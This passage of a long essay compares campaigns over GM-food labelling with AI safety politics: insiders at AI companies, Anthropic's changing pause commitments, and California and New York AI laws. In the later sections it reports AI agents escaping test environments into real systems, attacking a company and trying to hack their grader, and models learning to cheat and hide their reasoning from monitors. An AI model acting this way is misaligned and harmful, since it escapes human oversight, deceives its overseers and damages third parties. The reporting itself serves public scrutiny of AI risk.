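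The ban was fairly easy to win because hardly anyone in Mendocino grew GM crops, but for the same reason it changed little. It did not cover food in shops, so grocers there could still sell corn flakes made from GM maize. Two other Californian counties adopted bans that year, while voters in three more rejected them. The industry then turned to state legislatures, and more than a dozen states passed laws that overrode local rules on seeds, which blocked bans in every county of those states.

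### Why national groups chose labels

A label law would affect everyone who bought groceries, and support for one was broad but shallower than it looked. In a 2013 New York Times poll, 93 per cent of Americans wanted labels on food with GM ingredients. But when researchers at Rutgers University asked people that year what information was missing from food labels, only 7 per cent mentioned genetic modification. In a 2015 Oklahoma State University survey, about 80 per cent also wanted labels on food that contained DNA, as nearly all food does.

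Campaigners for labels appealed to a "right to know", which people could support without believing that GM food was dangerous. This was useful because most scientific bodies had found no such danger. But the argument did not win over many scientists. In 2012 the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed mandatory labels, saying they would alarm people for no reason.

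Organic food companies also had money to spend on campaigning for labels. Federal organic standards forbid GM ingredients, so a label on competitors' products would help organic sales. Gary Hirshberg, chairman of the yoghurt company Stonyfield Farm, led a national campaign called Just Label It. A complete ban on GM food would have suited such companies less well because it would have removed one of their selling points.

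### California and Vermont

Proposition 37, on the Californian ballot in November 2012, would have required most processed food with GM ingredients to carry the words "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" or similar wording. It would also have let private citizens sue companies that did not comply. In September a poll found 61 per cent of voters in favour. Opponents then advertised heavily about higher grocery bills, lawsuits and the measure's many exemptions, which included restaurant meals and meat from animals that had eaten GM feed. Opponents spent about $46 million in all, including over $8 million from Monsanto, while supporters spent about $9 million. The measure lost by 51.4 per cent to 48.6.

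Similar measures failed narrowly in Washington in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, where the margin was 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. In Washington, a court later fined the Grocery Manufacturers Association $18 million for hiding which food companies had paid for its campaign.

Vermont's legislature passed a label law in 2014 without a public vote. Connecticut and Maine had already passed such laws, but theirs would take effect only if other states joined in, while Vermont's had a fixed date of 1 July 2016. Vermont's legislators had also learned from a defeat in 1996, when a federal appeals court blocked the state's labels for milk from cows treated with an engineered hormone because Vermont had defended them only by citing consumers' interest. They therefore opened the new law with findings about health, the environment and religious practice. California had needed to keep safety out of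 its case for the reactor law, but Vermont had a legal reason to include safety, even though campaigners elsewhere were insisting that labels were only about choice.

Fewer than 650,000 people live in Vermont, and food companies did not want to print separate packages for them. Campbell Soup announced in January 2016 that it would label its products nationwide, and General Mills, Mars and others followed.

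### The federal law and the scannable code

The industry wanted Congress to stop other states from copying Vermont. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have pre-empted state labeling laws and made disclosure voluntary, but it stalled in the Senate. The compromise that President Obama signed on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect, also pre-empted those laws but made disclosure compulsory. Manufacturers could disclose with words, a symbol or a code that shoppers would scan with a phone.

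The law required the Agriculture Department to study whether shoppers could use the codes. The department concluded that shoppers could not under ordinary conditions. It kept the codes anyway, saying Congress had left it no choice, but added a text-message option. Its rules, mandatory from 2022, also exempted food so refined that tests could not detect modified DNA. This exemption mattered particularly to the beet sugar industry, because nearly all American sugar beets are GM and Hershey had already switched to cane sugar.

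The Center for Food Safety sued in 2020 on behalf of retailers and campaign groups. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed with the plaintiffs about refined food, because a food may contain something that a test misses. It also ordered the lower court to strike down the rules on codes and text messages. But the judges let the department keep the word "bioengineered", which shoppers had called confusing, in place of the familiar "GMO".

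On 3 August 2026 the lower court cancelled the refined-food exemption and the code and text-message options, effective 1 January 2028. It rejected the department's request for another year. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, the department planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food that summer and new rules on digital disclosure in spring 2027. Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026) reports that the department had not submitted the first proposal for White House review by 26 August.

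Tortilla chips made from GM maize, in which tests can still find the modified DNA, are labelled "bioengineered" rather than "genetically modified". Refined oil from the same maize can go unlabelled under the exemption for foods in which modified DNA is undetectable.

| | Tortilla chips | Refined corn oil |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA policy of 1992** | No label | No label |
| **Proposition 37, had it passed** | "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" | The same |
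| **Vermont, July 2016** | "Produced with Genetic Engineering", or "Partially Produced" | "Produced with Genetic Engineering" |
| **Federal rules, 2022 to 2027** | "Contains a bioengineered food ingredient", a symbol, a code or a text-message number | Usually no label |
| **From 2028, if the department writes no new rules** | The words or the symbol | The words or the symbol, if any modified DNA remains |

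Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) treats the ruling as the end of the refined-food loophole, which it says covers about 70 per cent of GM ingredients. That may be premature, because the Ninth Circuit rejected the broader argument that every food made from a GM crop needs a label, and the law lets the department decide how much modified material a food must contain before it needs one. The department might use that power to exempt many of the same products again.

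### The companies' law and the campaigners' market

The 2016 law gave food companies most of what they wanted. Besides pre-empting state labelling laws and letting companies choose a disclosure format, it exempts restaurants and does not count meat, milk or eggs as bioengineered just because the animal ate GM feed. It sets no fines, whereas Vermont could have fined a company $1,000 a day, and it gives the Agriculture Department no power to recall an unlabelled product. This was co-optation in the later sense, because the companies adopted the campaigners' demand for disclosure but conceded rather little of its substance.

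The Organic Trade Association supported the compromise, which let certified organic food carry a "non-GMO" claim without further proof. The Organic Consumers Association, which grew out of one of Rifkin's campaign groups, saw this as a betrayal, and its activists threw about $2,000 in banknotes onto the Senate floor. Dr. Bronner's, a soap company that had helped pay for the state campaigns, resigned from the trade association. All three had asked for labels, but agreeing on a moderate demand had not kept the movement together.

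Meanwhile some critics had created their own label. Two grocery stores started the Non-GMO Project in 2007, and companies pay to have their products checked and to print its butterfly seal on the package. By the late 2010s the seal was on more than 50,000 products with sales of about $26 billion a year. It is stricter than federal law in one useful way, since it covers what farm animals eat, but it also appears on salt, which has no genes.

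Julie Guthman, a geographer who studies Californian farming, identified a problem with this kind of label before the seal reached the shops. *The Polanyian Way?* (2007) argues that voluntary food labels such as organic and fair trade extend the market, although their supporters regard them as a defence against it. A private body sets the standard, producers pay to meet it, and they recover the cost by charging more than competitors who do not qualify. The label therefore protects only people who can afford the higher price, and only against hazards that enough shoppers will pay to avoid. Producers who have paid for the label also have a reason to keep it exclusive.

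This fits the Non-GMO Project well, since its seal would be worthless if GM crops disappeared. It fits the federal law less well, because a compulsory label puts the cost on the company that uses GM ingredients, and anyone who buys the food can read it without paying extra. But Guthman's wider point, that labels leave shoppers to do a regulator's job, applies to both.

### What the label was worth

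The 2016 law was a gain for people who wanted to know what they were buying. The FDA had refused to require disclosure for twenty-four years, and the industry's own bill would have left it voluntary. The law may also give critics some leverage over sellers. Natural Grocers, a chain of 162 shops that tries not to stock GM food, told the court that it spends a good deal on identifying refined GM ingredients and could rely on federal labels if they covered those ingredients. In Europe, supermarkets that rejected labelled food did more against GM crops than most governments did, but the large American chains have shown little wish to do the same.

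The law did very little for people who objected to the crops themselves. It doesn't affect patents, weedkillers or what farmers plant. It also left open the gap in the 1992 policy, so consultation with the FDA is still voluntary. In June 2012, months before the vote on Proposition 37, the American Medical Association said that there was no scientific case for GM labels but that the government should require safety assessments before new GM foods went on sale. The ballot campaigns still spent their money on labeling, even though a respected body had called for this stronger measure.

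The labels may even have helped the industry. In *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes Toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), the economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country before and after Vermont's labels appeared. Opposition to GM food fell by 19 per cent in Vermont relative to elsewhere, perhaps because people felt more in control once they could see what they were buying. The study covered one small state over a short period, and Vermont's labels used plainer words than the federal ones. But the result is what Mathiesen would have expected of a positive reform, and it suggests that food companies had spent tens of millions of dollars fighting labels that made their customers less worried.

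## AI safety researchers inside the AI companies

Many of the people who most feared advanced AI went to work for the companies building it, and a few founded those companies. Greenpeace, by contrast, never tried to make genetically modified crops safer by working for Monsanto. The AI researchers mainly worried that people would lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They used the term alignment for the technical problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend, and many decided that they could work on it properly only with access to the most powerful models.

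### From fearing AI to building it

The pattern goes back at least to 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who later called for shutting down advanced AI development, introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel at a party. Thiel soon gave them their first major investment, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, which they said could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful rival came close to building AI that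 outperformed people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The researchers agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those present. Under these principles, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Like the biologists, they accepted that the work should go ahead, but they had not paused any of it first, and no funding agency turned their principles into rules.

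Seven senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. This was the second time in six years that people who distrusted a leading AI laboratory had responded by starting another one.

### The case for working inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when he entered the field he was haunted by the question of whether to work on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and is not fixed like the odds in a dice roll, as some people imagined. Developers decide how carefully to train a model, how hard to look for dangerous behaviour, and whether to hold the model back "when something looks wrong". If many organisations can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal whether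 careful ones are among those that do.

On this view, refusing to take part does not stop the technology. It denies people the benefits or, as Amodei (2026) wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He expects enormous benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

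Insiders also hope to change how other companies behave, through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic competes with other companies for a small number of skilled researchers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Outside campaigners can't apply this pressure because they don't compete for the same researchers.

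Working inside a company also gives safety researchers access to its models. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that period to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", but considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Outsiders can test released models, but employees can also study unreleased ones and watch how training changes them, so they may be the first to know that governments need a warning.

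Some safety researchers add that this kind of work improves a person's judgement. Someone who wants a company to adopt a cheap precaution has to understand its training methods, budgets and internal politics, and has to persuade engineers who will notice a mistake. A campaigner who wants AI stopped can win support from people who know none of this, so her errors may go uncorrected. But outsiders can master detail too. Henry Kendall did so with reactor cooling, though he needed the Atomic Energy Commission's own documents, and campaigners for a pause on AI have protested about specific testing promises that Google DeepMind made. They find it harder to have frank conversations with people inside the companies.

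The weakest part of the case is the belief that others would build the technology anyway. It was probably true of AI in general, but each new company that acted on it gave the others another rival to fear. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic leads its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best current practices are far from good enough, the first race does not justify the second.

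### Promises to pause

Insiders needed some way to show that they would stop if the danger became too great. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to filter dangerous requests and answers, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. If it could not do so in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as Anthropic put it in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

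Anthropic had imposed this conditional ban on itself and would also decide whether the condition had been met. Even so, it developed better filters for chemical and biological weapons to comply, and turned on the full safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Within months of the original announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

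The promises had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might also adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

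### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that has no general promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept all its existing safeguards.

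Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also admitted that its danger levels had been much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and some of the security that the later levels might require was beyond any single company.

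Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a danger level, because reaching one could force it into expensive precautions or a pause.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of a large team of top AI researchers, but the company cannot protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or invoke an exception that applied when rivals were careless. Under the February 2026 version, it promises to delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. If even one competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic may continue, but it must publish a report on the risks.

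Neither condition for a delay is likely to apply. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no one is about to catch up. The other condition fails if even one serious competitor is careless. In practice, the decision to pause now depends mostly on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders at the time.

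Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but later viewed it more favourably. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and thought it better to say so than to keep a promise it would not honour. The new policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that are never released to the public. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. A company that stopped work would also have warned governments far more convincingly than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on.

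Anthropic lost some trust by making the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its word. They had a point, because Anthropic had let people believe that its promise to pause was firmer than the written terms made it. Its argument about competition may well be correct, but it could have made the same argument when it made the promise in 2023.

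### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

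Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. This is the usual argument for working inside the companies, but Coxon came to see it as a reason to leave. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to continue.

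Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was making an honest effort, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. His percentage is a personal estimate. His remark about the missing plan carries more weight because it describes work he leads.

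The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already seeking a ban on superintelligence, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a strong supporter of racing China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Axios also notes that Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that more senior people had been giving similar warnings for years. His warning seems to have drawn more attention because he resigned, which made it hard to dismiss as advertising.

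Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

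His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies supported the call.

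### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.

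The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, two Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They shared a criticism, but such a broad group could hardly agree on a remedy, and the statement proposes no law, pause or safeguard. Some signatories work for companies that could gain from a weaker Anthropic.

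Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' charges that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The charge about the pause is accurate, but it is unfair to say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", as the statement does, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The statement singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", although its rivals were building similar systems. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because doing so makes them harder to accuse of hypocrisy.

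A week later, Mills (2026) described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Training that rewards high scores had taught models to cheat, and some models had learned to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies could solve these problems. Others wanted to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profits first.

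OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, offered some evidence that it would. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that after training each model that advances the field, the company will wait fourteen days before using it to help build better ones. Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and speed limits. He still considered a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe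 that nobody could build AI safely. That promise leaves the company to judge the evidence, whereas in its old policy it had tried to specify in advance what evidence would force a pause.

### Were the insiders co-opted?

Philip Selznick's work on the Tennessee Valley Authority suggests that when an organisation absorbs people, we should ask what they could do to it if it refused their demands. The insiders' record at OpenAI is discouraging. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had legal control of the company, dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Until that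 month, departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned.

Safety researchers had more influence at Anthropic, where they were among the founders. No outsider could have ordered the weapons filters, the delay in training or the access for evaluators. The company also says in its current policy that it will not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But most of these gains are voluntary, so they are not policy wins in the sense of binding decisions. A company can easily withdraw them, as happened with the pause promise.

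The companies gained a lot in return, including recruits and safety research that improved their products. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and some of them presumably now make its models more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, showed how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that was awkward to use into ChatGPT.

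This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a company is doing safety research or just improving its product. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study from the Center for AI Safety by Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. On many of the tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". Scores on some other tests, such as those of resistance to users who try to get round a model's safeguards, did not rise with ability. The study gives outsiders a good reason to ask what a safety score measures, though it does not show that any company set out to deceive.

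The companies also gained influence over their own regulation. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed seventeen experts about regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues governments considered. Such interviews show what experts worry about, not how often capture happens. But California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the companies' own safety policies to write their laws. The insiders can reasonably count this as their largest achievement, though someone worried about capture would object that the industry helped design its own rules.

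Outside organisations are not fully independent either. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $530 million to work on AI risk. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic, though he has reportedly moved that stake into a separate nonprofit. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, married Amodei's sister Daniela, who also co-founded Anthropic, and he joined the company in January 2025. Justen, who describes these connections, discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer. These ties don't prove that money changed anyone's opinion, but they do mean that Anthropic's critics and its staff have often depended on the same small group of people and the same money.

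The best check on the insiders' claims so far came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That main reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

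## Laws that require AI safeguards

METR could review Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic chose to show it the evidence, and the company can refuse next time. A law can make such outside reviews compulsory. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, tried to pass a law requiring them in California in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a milder law in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar ones. In the summer of 2026, California officials found that their law did not require OpenAI to tell them that its AI agents had hacked another company.

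### The bill Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's second bill, puts SB 1047's maximum penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

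The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as one of the bill's three co-sponsors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

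In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But he thought the bill might give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. The complaint about size was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a law that had the same computing threshold but required far less of the companies.

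### Disclosure instead of standards

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and policy experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state "trust but verify". Companies would explain how they managed risks, and others would check. Wiener based his second bill, SB 53, on the group's report.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with a model above the computing threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It must also follow the plan, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about certain incidents. But the developer decides what the plan contains and how much risk is acceptable.

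In the bill's last weeks, legislators removed much of its verification "to address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. They dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the range of incidents that a company must report. The July draft required a company to tell the state if thieves copied a model's weights, which would let them train away its safeguards. The final law requires this only if the theft leads to injury or death.

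The protection for whistleblowers shrank too, a change Winshell (2025) examines in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The protection now covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed a danger would have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. Legislators also barred local governments from regulating these models, so no Californian city can do what Cambridge did with recombinant DNA in 1977.

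It is hard to say which company obtained which cut. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics took part in the discussions, and that Anthropic gave technical help. Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer" when asked who had made the individual edits.

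### Why the sponsors asked for less

The obvious reason SB 53 focused on disclosure is that Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill and would have to sign the next one. But the sponsors also argued that nobody yet knew which harms AI would cause, so the state should first collect the information it would need to write better rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind the bill, called this "evidence-generating policy". In a letter quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), his group also assured legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

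That made the bill difficult to oppose, but it also meant the bill would change little at first. It mainly turned companies' voluntary safety policies into promises the state could enforce. A company can still weaken its policy, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Asking for less won over Newsom and gained Anthropic's full support, but the trade associations still objected. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, complained of "hypothetical risks" and impractical burdens.

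Public opinion does not seem to have forced the sponsors to compromise. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more than 14,000 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety ahead of innovation, and Americans also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies. The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, so it doesn't measure what voters thought of SB 53. The results still suggest that the resistance came mainly from companies and politicians.

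### New York copies the compromise

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It was closer to SB 1047, requiring yearly audits, setting fines of up to $30 million and banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). California's sponsors had accepted a weak law as a first step, and Hochul was now using it to weaken New York's bill. Bores and Gounardes won back a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office with power to write further rules, but they lost the audits and the ban on risky releases. In *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers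 still got some wins* (2025), Bores told City & State that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions in detail.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
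| **Main requirements** | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, no unreasonably risky release | Published safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports, protection for some whistleblowers | Published safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports, registration with the state |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
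| **Maximum fine** | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Main opponents** | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Chamber of Commerce | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other trade groups | Technology and venture capital firms |
| **Cuts** | The whole bill | Audits, contractors' protection, nine-tenths of the maximum fine, reports of thefts that hurt nobody | Audits, ban on risky releases, employees' protection, nine-tenths of the maximum fines |

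### Attempts to override the states

AI companies wanted a single national rule, as food companies had when Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules" and asked him to imagine the Space Race if each state had regulated transistors. It wanted California to treat companies as complying with state law if they followed federal or international frameworks.

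Republicans in Congress had already tried something much broader in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill before many members had noticed the moratorium. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the alliance that formed against it, which included Bernie Sanders, union leaders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and seventeen Republican governors. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Many in the alliance cared most about children's safety or the rights of states, so AI safety groups owe the survival of their state laws partly to people who had other reasons to defend them.

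President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the White House also urged Congress to pre-empt them. Congress had not done so by December 2026.

Meanwhile the federal government began to control some releases itself. In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October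 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Officials who opposed AI regulation had stopped two models for nineteen days, which no state safety law had done. But SB 1047 would have set companies' obligations in advance and required them to undergo audits. Outsiders can check much less under the federal framework, and in November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

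### The hack that nobody had to report

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law required only "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but announced no penalty.

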